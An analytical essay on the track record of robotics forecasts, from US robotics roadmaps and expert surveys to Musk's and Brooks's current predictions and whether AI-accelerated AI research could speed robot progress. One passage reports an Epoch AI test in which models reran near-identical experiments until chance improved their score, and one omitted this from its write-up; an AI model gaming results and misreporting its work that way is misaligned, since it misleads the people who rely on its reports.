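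The assembly entry comes from two editions later. In *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, Christensen, Amato and colleagues (2021) still wanted set-up to take less time than the job itself. The 2013 contributors thought that Baxter, a $22,000 robot that workers could teach by demonstration, changed the business case for automation. Its maker, Rethink Robotics, was another company that Brooks founded, and it sold thousands of robots between 2012 and 2018. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that one of the company's later Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, close to the 40,000-hour life that RethinkX assumes. Yet by Christensen and colleagues' figures, robots designed to work beside people made up only 3% of the industrial robots that companies installed in 2018.

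Some predictions reappeared in the next edition. UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016) contains the sentence "A major wave of companion robots is about to enter the market." About four years later, Christensen and colleagues used the same sentence.

I doubt that a lack of investment explains why the roadmaps' goals were missed. The contributors were asking Congress for money, and in 2013 they wrote that the country could realise their vision in 15 years "with appropriate investments". The United States fell from fourth in the world in robot adoption in 2009 to tenth by the time of the 2024 edition (Computing Community Consortium, 2024), so perhaps the investments never came. But the 2013 edition also lists South Korea's $100 million a year for robotics and the European Commission's $600 million, and nobody in those places met the goals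 for driving or robot hands on time either.

### What experts expected in 2014 and 2016

Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* collected experts' predictions for 2025 in 2014. Those who expected AI to have a good or neutral effect on jobs often made cautious predictions about robots. The science writer Fred Hapgood correctly predicted that people would still wait on tables, even in medium-quality restaurants. Liam Pomfret, a doctoral student, expected robots to have little impact outside manufacturing. He was wrong about warehouses, where Amazon alone has deployed over a million robots, but nearly right about most other places. These forecasters are a biased sample, because people who expect slow automation have less reason to worry about jobs. About half of Pew's experts expected worse effects on jobs.

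A better test comes from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked when it would be feasible for machines to do particular tasks, and three of the tasks needed a robot body:

- Folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. The median answer was 5.6 years, or early 2022. Robots still miss this, particularly with jeans and inside-out T-shirts.
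- Assembling any Lego set from its pieces and instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware. The median was 8.4 years, or late 2024. Generalist's robots have built things with Lego, but "any set" is a far harder standard, and no robot appears to meet it.
- Beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot. The median was 11.8 years, or spring 2028. Nobody seems to have staged that exact race, but Honor's robot kept up a pace in April 2026 that would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it.

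The same researchers, surveyed in the same year, were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about running. They were far more wrong about mathematics. Their median forecast for AI that could routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals was 43 years, or about 2059, but AI systems already prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Most of the respondents worked on machine learning rather than robots, so one might have expected them to forecast mathematics better than laundry.

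### Brooks's list

Brooks's 2018 list is the most useful of these records because he published it in advance, separated laboratory demonstrations from products, and has reviewed it every year. Each "no earlier than" date is a lower bound. The table shows how Brooks scored its main robot predictions in mid-2026.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory: no earlier than 2026. Expensive product: 2030. Affordable product: 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet |
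| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Open |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory: no earlier than 2025. In use: 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
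| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

He judged the two 2028 predictions ahead of time because he had seen almost no progress in eight of the ten years. For parcels, he points to a 2019 film in which a humanoid gets out of a van and climbs three steps to a porch with one scooter in the way. He thinks robots are not much closer to doing even that for real. He doesn't count food-delivery robots because every delivery takes at least three people: one to load the food, one to take it out and a remote operator for emergencies.

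These verdicts look right on the available evidence, but they prove less than they seem to, because a "no earlier than" prediction cannot be wrong by being too cautious. Someone who in 2018 had predicted "no earlier than 2050" for every robot skill would have an almost perfect score today without having told anyone anything useful.

Brooks scored seven more predictions in the same post, covering cars, robots and spaceflight. Six were lower bounds, and all six held. If he had been only 90% sure of each, and they were independent, all six would still hold 53% of the time (0.9^6), so we can't tell from this result whether he was 90% or 99% sure. The seventh was an upper bound, that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, and it failed. He writes that another upper bound, a large city district closed to human drivers by 2031, is "in grave danger". When Brooks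 predicted that something would happen by a certain year, he has tended to be too early. In January he judged his whole list "a little too optimistic", though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

He doesn't always treat his lower bounds as lower bounds. In mid-2026 he wrote that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had managed a laboratory demonstration. But if those dates are lower bounds, a long delay would make the predictions true. He seems to have also had expected dates in mind, and his expected date for a home robot is now clearly later than 2030.

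Brooks also scores his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. A stricter judge would add that language models are deep learning, as he explains in the same scorecard. His prediction about hands will be hard to score because "generally available" could describe a hand that is on sale now. In 2025 he added that the dexterity of robots in use would stay "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Both predictions could come true if companies sell many robot hands but none is very good.

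### Driverless cars since 1987

When a car drove itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, nobody could have known that a sizeable driverless taxi service was more than thirty years away. Forecasts made much later, when the technology looked nearly ready, are more instructive.

The roadmap's ten-year goal was a car that could drive in any city and on unpaved roads. If the goal dates from 2009, it was due in 2019. In the 2013 edition, it was due in 2023. Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016) quotes the goal almost unchanged, with a date of 2026, which was still ten years away.

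In 2016 the roadmap's organisers reported that driverless cars had "far outpaced" the 2013 predictions. Henrik Christensen, its lead editor, said that children born that year would never have to learn to drive. The oldest of them will turn 16 in 2032. In the same talk he said that robot grippers were behind schedule, and UC San Diego quotes him comparing the best robots' grasp to a one-year-old's. He was right about the grippers, but on driving he may have made the same mistake that Karpathy made after a perfect Waymo ride in about 2014, taking rapid progress as a sign that the work was nearly done.

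Sceptics made mistakes too. William Schrader, who co-founded the early internet provider PSINet, told Pew that society would not allow "free roving self-driving vehicles" by 2025. In 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers in five major American cities and Amazon's Zoox had smaller services in two. An unnamed technology policy expert was more accurate, predicting that driverless cars would arrive within about five years but take more than 13 to grow beyond a niche. Another of Pew's respondents predicted "highly visible screw-ups" and a backlash. In 2023 a car from General Motors' Cruise service dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another car. GM suspended the service, then closed it down in December 2024.

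Where Waymo's cars drive, they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so they have probably met the roadmap's 2018 standard for safety. They are nowhere near its standard for coverage, which was any modern town. Because the two results differ, a forecaster could defend either yes or no as the correct answer to "Will driverless cars work by 2026?"

Brooks's predictions for taxis also depend on wording. He predicted that service would not reach ten major US cities before 2025, or 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. In mid-2026 he called the 50-city prediction correct, since Waymo was heading for ten cities that year and would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. By October it was in about 15 and would have to grow a little more than threefold, so he is still likely to be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

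To his credit, Brooks made his 50-city prediction easier to prove wrong by counting cars that get help from remote staff, which he had not originally meant to count. He doesn't mention doing the same for his prediction that no driverless taxi would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, before 2032. Waymo's passengers already choose where to start and finish within a zone, though the car may stop a short walk away. That prediction has arguably failed by six years or more if cars with remote help count, but if they don't, Brooks can still say that nobody has a driverless taxi. He has warned that the meaning of "humanoid robot" will change as that of "self-driving car" did, and that the successful robots called humanoids will have wheels and perhaps three arms. Anyone forecasting humanoids today should therefore specify what would make the forecast true.

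### Too early or too late?

The next table compares the time that forecasters allowed with the time that has passed. For the bet, the forecast is Hall's.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Years so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-cleaning robot (1991) | 19 | 36, not yet done | At least 1.9 |
| Driving in any modern town (2013) | 5 | Over 13, not yet done | At least 2.7 |
| Folding laundry like a shop employee (2016) | 5.6 | 10.5, not yet done | At least 1.9 |
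| Assembling any Lego set (2016) | 8.4 | 10.5, apparently not yet done | At least 1.25 |
| Outrunning people over 5 km (2016) | 11.8 | About 10 | About 0.8 |

Moravec's 2008 forecast that a robot would do simple chores by 2010 would have a far higher ratio than any of these. Such forecasts may seem to suggest that predictions about robots are always too early, and that people should read "ten years" as "twenty".

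Part of that pattern comes from the date on which we check. If no robot can do a task yet, the only forecasts we can show to be wrong are the ones that were too early. A 1991 forecast that robots would clean houses in 2060 may turn out to be thirty years too late, but we can't know that until robots can clean houses. A fair count of errors in both directions therefore has to include the things robots have learned to do, which articles about failed predictions rarely mention.

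Hardly anyone remembers a forecast that was too low for robot vacuums or Amazon's warehouse robots. According to the 2013 roadmap, people had bought more than 6 million robot vacuums, and sales of household robots were growing by 20% or more a year. If the total number of vacuums sold had grown at 20% a year, it would have reached about 64 million in 2026. Makers now build roughly half that number every year. Amazon's warehouse robots increased from about 200,000 in 2020 to more than a million.

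Brooks gives an example from outside robotics. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he wrote his list and 582 times by January 2026, a growth rate of 38% a year. He had made no prediction about it and says he did not foresee such growth. He also nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall from around $13,000 to $200. He sensibly left that out because he knew too little about the subject, but it means that even a list published in advance has been through some selection.

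People who publish forecasts are also an unrepresentative sample. The roadmap's contributors wanted research funds and company founders want investors, so both have reasons to name early dates. A cautious engineer who expected laundry robots in 2035 probably never wrote that forecast down.

Robots have beaten the forecasts for movement on open, marked courses, but not in cluttered places such as a staircase with shoes on it. Running has come sooner than forecast and laundry later, and Christensen saw a similar split between movement and handling in 2016. The split doesn't hold for all movement, though. The roadmap's driving goals are at least as late as its goals for hands, and no one has shown a robot that can get around almost any American home.

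### How much the record counts after 2022

Nearly all these forecasts were made before 2022, when language models became widely used, and before developers built robots on top of them. Robots' long failure to fold laundry is mostly evidence about older methods, and few forecasts about the newer ones can be scored yet.

One of the old problems has since been partly solved. Christensen and colleagues wrote in their 2020 edition that universal picking, the ability to grasp almost any object of any shape, was still unsolved after more than 40 years of research. Anyone extrapolating from those years would have expected it to take many more. Yet by February 2026 Amazon's Vulcan warehouse robot, though not quite universal, was good enough for commercial work. The 2016 survey's error about mathematics also shows that experts can predict AI advances decades too late, and the software that controls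 robots now draws on similar AI methods.

I would therefore give the old record less weight when forecasting the date of a first laboratory demonstration. I would no longer routinely double the number of years in such a forecast, and I would allow for the chance that the demonstration comes sooner than forecast. Hanson's advice to ask the veterans also looks weaker now, because their experience of slow progress comes from methods that developers are replacing.

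The record of past forecasts is still strong evidence about when robots will become reliable and widely used. Better AI models don't make a gearbox last longer or give a company ten thousand hours of testing in real homes. Driverless cars benefited from rapid advances in AI throughout the past decade, yet they still operate in only a small part of the country. For a robot that ordinary households can buy and depend on, doubling the time developers predict remains a reasonable starting point, though this rule is based on only a handful of cases.

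## What forecasters say now and why they differ

Much of the gap between current forecasts comes from people predicting different events, but some of it is real disagreement. In January 2026 the head of Nvidia said humanoids would reach human-level ability within the year. Rodney Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. Anyone who wants to correct developers' dates by doubling the time until them must first work out which event each date refers to.

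### Predictions with a name and a date

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the Optimus humanoid, made the boldest prediction about how many robots there will be. On September 1, 2026, he told a G20 session that in ten years there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots", according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). He estimated that each could produce five times as much as a human worker, so together they would outproduce humanity. A robot that never stopped would work 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so to produce five times as much it would also have to work faster than a person. Today's handling robots are much slower than people.

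Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the boldest prediction about skill. When asked at the CES trade show in January how long humanoids would take to reach human-level ability, he answered "This year," TechSpot (2026) reports. In the same session he called fine motor skills "extremely hard", because hands are difficult to build and robots lack touch. He expected walking to improve first, then large movements and grasping, and fine dexterity last. He seems to have been right about the order, but with less than four weeks of 2026 left, he was wrong about human-level ability if that includes what people can do with their hands.

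Huang has also predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics. He said in 2025 that it was around the corner and in January 2026 that it was "nearly here", according to *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics* (Goldman, 2026). The prediction includes no date or test, so nobody can show it to be wrong.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a lecture at Oxford that in April 2028 bipedal robots would begin to do "useful work in the real-world in partnership with human tradespeople" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). A few robots carrying tools for electricians would be enough to fulfill this prediction.

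Brooks's *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* covers the period to January 1, 2036. Three of the five predictions are about quantum computers, neural computation and language models. On driverless cars, Brooks says that Waymo and Zoox are the only American companies that matter and that human intervention rate is the key metric. On humanoids, he predicts that "deployable dexterity" will stay "pathetic" and that walking robots will remain too dangerous to be close to people "without new types of mechanical systems". That condition weakens the safety prediction, because if a safe walking robot goes on sale in 2033, Brooks can say that someone invented a new mechanism.

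Morgan Stanley expects roughly a billion humanoids by 2050, a number Musk expects fourteen years earlier. It expects the market to be worth $5 trillion by then, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026). Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, Fortune (2026) reports.

### The arithmetic of a billion humanoids

Musk's own numbers have changed a good deal:

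- In October 2024 he forecast at least 10 billion humanoids by 2040, at $20,000 to $25,000 each, according to Saba and Makary (2024), in *Elon Musk*.
- In January 2026 he expected humanoids to outnumber people within three to five years, Sun (2026) reports. That would take more than 8 billion robots by early 2031.
- In May he expected at least 100 million within five years and perhaps a billion, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026).
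- In September he allowed ten years for the billion.

Forecasts start from a very small market. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, but only 6,000 of them were full-size robots with AI control, according to EconoTimes.

If makers build 60,000 humanoids in 2026, output has to grow about 2.5-fold every year for the total to pass a billion by the end of 2036. Shipments have recently grown faster than that. Output in 2030 would be about 2.3 million, which Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable if demand jumps. The later years are implausible, because in 2036 alone factories would have to build about 570 million humanoids, roughly six times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year.

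Tesla's own targets fall far short of this. *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (Phillips, 2026) reports a target of a million robots a year for the line in Fremont and roughly 10 million a year for a later line in Austin. If both lines ran at full capacity starting tomorrow, they would build about 110 million robots in ten years. Musk also said that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any product Tesla had made, because everything in it is new.

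The market research firm Berg Insight expects annual humanoid shipments to reach 26 million in 2040, according to I-Connect007. If shipments grew at a constant percentage rate from its figure of 16,000 for 2026, the total by the end of 2036 would be about 8 million, less than a hundredth of Musk's billion. Both are forecasts of the number of humanoids, so differences in wording can't explain much of the gap.

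Forecasts of revenue in 2035 also vary widely. Interact Analysis expects $15 billion (Robotics 24/7, *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*), and Goldman Sachs expects $38 billion (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025, *Are humanoid robots creepy?*). Barclays expects between $40 billion and $200 billion, according to Sun, though CNN gives only the top figure. At $20,000 a robot, $15 billion would buy 750,000 humanoids and $200 billion would buy 10 million. On the path to Musk's billion humanoids, makers would have to sell about 230 million in 2035.

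### Crowd forecasts and a conference vote

The forecasting site Metaculus combines probabilities that anyone can submit. On its question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video cost less than $20,000?*, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74% in July 2026. An earlier forecast for the same question, shown beside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), was 45%.

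The question's title specifies a price but not how reliable the robot must be, how much it must learn from video, or how new the tasks must be. Unitree's G1 already costs $13,500, and developers already train robot models partly on video, so a lenient judge might say yes well before any robot can tidy an unfamiliar bedroom. Forecasters appear to have noticed this, since Metaculus lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that make a yes more likely. The 74% therefore partly reflects how forecasters expect the question to be interpreted.

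Other robot questions have far fewer forecasters. *Questions by exmateriae* lists a question about when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house by themselves. The estimate from 16 people is August 2032. In February 2026 robots could not yet assemble a bookcase, and a house also needs wiring, plumbing and a roof. With so few forecasters, the date could move by years if one or two of them changed their minds.

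On the same page, 31 forecasters give an 80% chance that some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. By comparison, all the world's robotics companies raised $40.7 billion in 2025, according to robotics professor Bram Vanderborght. Metaculus forecasters are more cautious about household robots. In the 2024 question, 23 of them expected about 3.5 million humanoids to be sold for domestic tasks before 2031.

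Roboticists were much more sceptical in a debate at a 2025 conference in China on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80% of the 3,000 people attending voted no before the debate, and about 90% did afterwards. Ken Goldberg, who also voted no and co-wrote a *Science Robotics* article about the debate, told *Nautilus* that the result didn't surprise him, because people who work with robots know their limits.

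However, the extra ten points have little to do with robots' abilities. Goldberg attributes the change to the panellist Andra Keay's argument that American unemployment had stayed roughly constant through the arrival of cars, aeroplanes, computers and the internet. A voter who accepted this argument could expect robots to be able to do most jobs by 2050 and still vote no, because people would find new jobs. The first vote is better evidence about robot skill, though it too mixes skill with economics. In that vote, about 600 of the people there expected humanoids to replace most workers within 25 years.

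### Forecasts that only seem to conflict

Clark's optimism and the conference's scepticism are compatible, because robots could start helping electricians in April 2028 without replacing most workers by 2050. The table sorts five forecasts by the kind of event they describe.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, April 2028 | Walking robots begin useful work beside tradespeople | First use |
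| Metaculus, before 2030 | A robot that learns from video costs under $20,000 | Affordable product |
| Brooks, to 2036 | Hands on robots in use stay far worse than human hands | Quality of the products in use |
| Musk, 2036 | More than a billion humanoids exist | Widespread use |
| Conference debate, 2050 | Humanoids replace most human workers | Effect on employment |

Brooks puts reshaping the economy on a separate time scale, after getting a technology to work at scale. He writes that scaling up is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. Someone who agrees with him could accept Clark's date and still expect Musk's to be decades too early.

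A sensible sceptic can also be wrong by confusing investment with deployment. The *State of AI* report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. Instead, it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. The mistake was to assume that investors would wait for robots to be useful. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* explains that the doubts were about deployment and may still prove right.

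### Musk and Brooks on the same questions

Musk predicted the number of humanoid robots and Brooks predicted the quality of their hands, so comparing their seemingly opposed views directly requires shared questions. Neither man has answered the questions below as worded, so the answers are inferred from what they have said.

| By January 1, 2036 | Musk | Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Can a robot that costs under $25,000 tidy an unfamiliar bedroom nine times in ten, with nobody steering? | Almost certainly | Possibly |
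| Can a robot on sale wire a computer inside its case as well as a technician? | Yes | No |
| Can walking humanoids work safely right beside people? | Yes | Only with new mechanisms |

Brooks and Musk are closest on the bedroom robot. Simple grippers on a wheeled base are enough for that job, so neither of Brooks's claims about humanoids rules it out. In 2018 he predicted that an affordable home robot would arrive no earlier than 2035, which is more discouraging, but a bedroom robot doesn't have to climb stairs. A probability of either 10% or 40% would be consistent with what he has written, while Musk's statements imply something above 90%. That is a large disagreement, though both men could consider themselves right about the same robot in 2036.

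Musk and Brooks disagree almost completely about whether robots will be able to wire a computer. Musk says Tesla has designed Optimus "to have full human dexterity", Phillips reports, while Brooks thinks no robot in use will come close to that. To learn which of them understands robots better, a forecaster should therefore watch progress on fine handwork more than the number of humanoids that companies ship.

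### How wording changed an expert panel's answer

Readers can misunderstand a number even when it comes from a careful survey. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Another 60 members are superforecasters, people who made very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments.

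One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would then say each scenario best matched what had happened. The Institute at first reported the average estimated share for the rapid scenario as the probability of that scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, describes this mistake.

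Suppose one panellist is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower. Another thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a boom so obvious that everybody will choose "rapid". Both answer 25%, so the average doesn't show how different their expectations are.

The phrase "best match" caused a second problem, because a panellist can choose the closest of three scenarios without expecting everything in it to happen. Someone might choose "rapid" because they expect fast progress in software, while expecting much less from robots. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted both criticisms and revised its report. According to comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, it changed that post too.

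A third criticism, made in a comment on titotal's post, is that even the slow scenario was optimistic about robots. In that scenario, household robots could make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional human guidance. At the time, Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought a general-purpose humanoid for chores would take "about another decade". Panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no way to say so, and the scenario may have made their other answers more optimistic.

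That criticism is weaker now than it was in 2025. Figure's robot already loads and unloads a dishwasher, apart from the cutlery, and the slow scenario allowed for a consistent environment and some help. Jonas and the Metaculus forecasters were also predicting a more capable robot than the one in the scenario. But researchers who want forecasts about household robots should still ask about them separately.

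The panel's latest date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also easy to misread, because it concerns only non-physical work and assumes that AGI arrives. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

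By this definition, a system could count as AGI without being able to pick up a sock, so the 2050 date isn't a forecast about robot nurses or builders. The date is also conditional, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%), although many readers will assume it is 50%.

This question avoided the earlier mistake because it was about the chance that more than half the panel would agree. The two panellists who answered 25% would now answer 0% and 25%.

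The panel's dates may also be too late. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Who makes the forecasts

Many forecasters stand to gain if people believe them. Musk has said that Optimus will make up 80% of Tesla's value (Rogelberg, 2025, *As EV sales continue to plummet, Elon Musk says Optimus robots will*). Cone and McLoughlin write that he reportedly won't receive his full pay package until Tesla sells a million humanoids. Nvidia sells the chips that many robots run on, and its CEO, Huang, told 200 journalists and analysts that robots are "AI immigrants" that could solve a labour shortage (eNCA, *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'*).

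Sceptics have commercial interests too. Brooks's warehouse-robot company would suffer if humanoids became good and cheap. RJ Scaringe, who heads the carmaker Rivian and chairs Mind Robotics, which builds robots for factories, told CNN that people evolved their shape for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. Makers of today's robots would also prefer that humanoids not replace their products. The industry's federation, the International Federation of Robotics, says in *Humanoid Robots* that "if and when" mass adoption will come is uncertain, and that humanoids will complement today's robots instead of replacing them.

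A forecast is weaker evidence when the forecaster has an interest in making it, though it may still be right. Musk would have reason to predict a billion robots whether or not he had seen anything impressive in Tesla's laboratory, so outsiders learn little from his prediction. A statement that hurts the speaker deserves more weight, as when Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, warned in August that factories could not yet adopt humanoids widely.

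Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Fortune reports that Silicon Valley researchers are more cautious about dates than Chinese researchers, whose government and factories are pushing humanoids into use faster. Most members of LEAP probably don't work on robots, so they may know a great deal about language models and little about robot hardware. Conference roboticists have the opposite problem. Nautilus asked Goldberg whether roboticists might share a blind spot, since their careers depend on the field avoiding a backlash against hype. He said no, because the technology isn't ready yet. That is a fair answer about 2025, but it doesn't show that roboticists can judge what robots will be able to do in 2050.

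A roboticist can be optimistic about progress in humanoids and still sceptical about using them today. In AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin describes a sudden improvement in the humanoids at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition. They fall less often, and most now learn to walk in simulation. This year the competition had 55 humanoid teams and a demonstration game with eleven robots a side. But he also says that humanoids are rarely the right solution for a job today, because a wheeled base is stable and much easier to control.

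### Which past to compare with

Forecasters who agree on the event, the date and the facts can still disagree about which earlier technology robots resemble. Brooks often compares humanoids with driverless cars, which took decades. Robot developers compare their models with language models, which improved within a few years. Bank of America compares the humanoid market with the car market.

The choice of growth rate greatly affects forecasts over ten or twenty years. The table shows when the total number of humanoids would reach a billion at three growth rates, starting from 60,000 in 2026.

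| Output grows like | Growth | Billionth humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Recent humanoid output | Doubles every 6 months | 2033 |
| Berg Insight's forecast | About 70% a year | 2043 |
| Industrial robot arms | Doubles every 8 years | About 2110 |

None of the three rows is a good forecast by itself. Growth from a tiny base nearly always slows, and robot arms are a mature product that most buyers can't use. Musk's date falls between the dates in the first two rows, so it is less absurd as an extrapolation than it sounds. But someone has to want the robots, and that depends on how skilled the robots are.

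Finally, forecasters differ because only some expect a break in the trend, after which robots would improve or multiply much faster than earlier data implied. Musk told the G20 session that robots would start building robots, slowly at first and then very fast. Vanderborght expects humanoids to become useful step by step, as engineers combine better sensors, motors and AI, rather than through a sudden breakthrough like ChatGPT.

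Clark has been both cautious and optimistic about bipedal robots. According to Key (2026), in 2025 he took an Amazon paper about a warehouse robot as a reason to "temper our expectations for bipedal robots", because the best results came from specialised hardware and a few carefully chosen tasks. He said he would be proved wrong if bipedal robots arrived at the same time as "a generally capable intelligence". A year later, he gave a date for the arrival of bipedal robots.

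Key suggests two possible reasons. The first is that the hardware improved, which the record-breaking half-marathon seemed to show, although a 50-minute run is not evidence that a robot can last a working week. The second is that Clark expects AI to remove the remaining obstacles. In the same lecture, he predicted that AI systems would design their own successors by December 2028. That is eight months after his date for the first useful bipeds, so his forecast for those robots doesn't depend on AI designing its successors, but everything he expects of robots in the 2030s presumably does. Two forecasters, one who gives that prediction a 5% chance and one who gives it 50%, could agree about every robot on sale today and still disagree by decades about when robots will match human skill.

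## Forecasting across a possible break in the trend

A forecaster can test the robots of 2026, and human bodies are good evidence that a machine with human skill is physically possible. Predicting when robots will reach the stages in between is harder. The error bands on robot price forecasts are based on how much prices varied in the past, so they are a poor guide to a decade in which the pace of progress changes.

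The usual argument for expecting a break in the trend has three premises: AI systems come to do most AI research, the resulting speedup in AI progress carries over to controlling and designing robots, and robots then help build more robots. If the first two hold, robots could gain skills quickly even while people still build them all. The third mostly affects how many robots there will be and what they cost.

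### AI research done by AI

The evidence for the first premise grew a good deal in the autumn of 2026. The AI evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

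The doubling is uncertain. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

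*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be boosting each researcher's labour to double the overall pace of AI progress. A model's ability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computing takes nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra puts the current boost to labour at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

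Results like these helped change the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is mathematics, where AI advanced very quickly because a computer can check whether an answer is right. AI research has a similar advantage, since a company can test whether a new recipe makes training more efficient without a theory of why. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

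AI does much worse when it has to carry out a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of AI-chip time each to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and one left this out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training still failed to match it.

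The two findings are compatible because METR studied a company where people still direct the work, while Epoch AI left the models to work alone. AI can make researchers several times as productive without being able to replace them. But Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the 15% will still hold in 2028.

### From better AI to better robots

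Faster AI research would matter for robots only if the improvements carry over to robotics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, noting that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't edit his videos. But he argues that learning algorithms are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it also works well for generating images. Robotics has already benefited in this way, since π0.7 builds on a network that Google had trained on pictures and text.

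Much of the progress in language models came from better data. Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data accounted for more of the improvement than design did, mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at producing synthetic data. An AI system could plausibly do similar work for robot developers, such as labelling recordings for speed and quality, but filtering can't supply recordings of tasks that nobody has recorded.

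Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues more broadly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He notes that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. He gives no figures for how well they do these tasks or how much engineering time they save, which are the figures a forecaster would most want.

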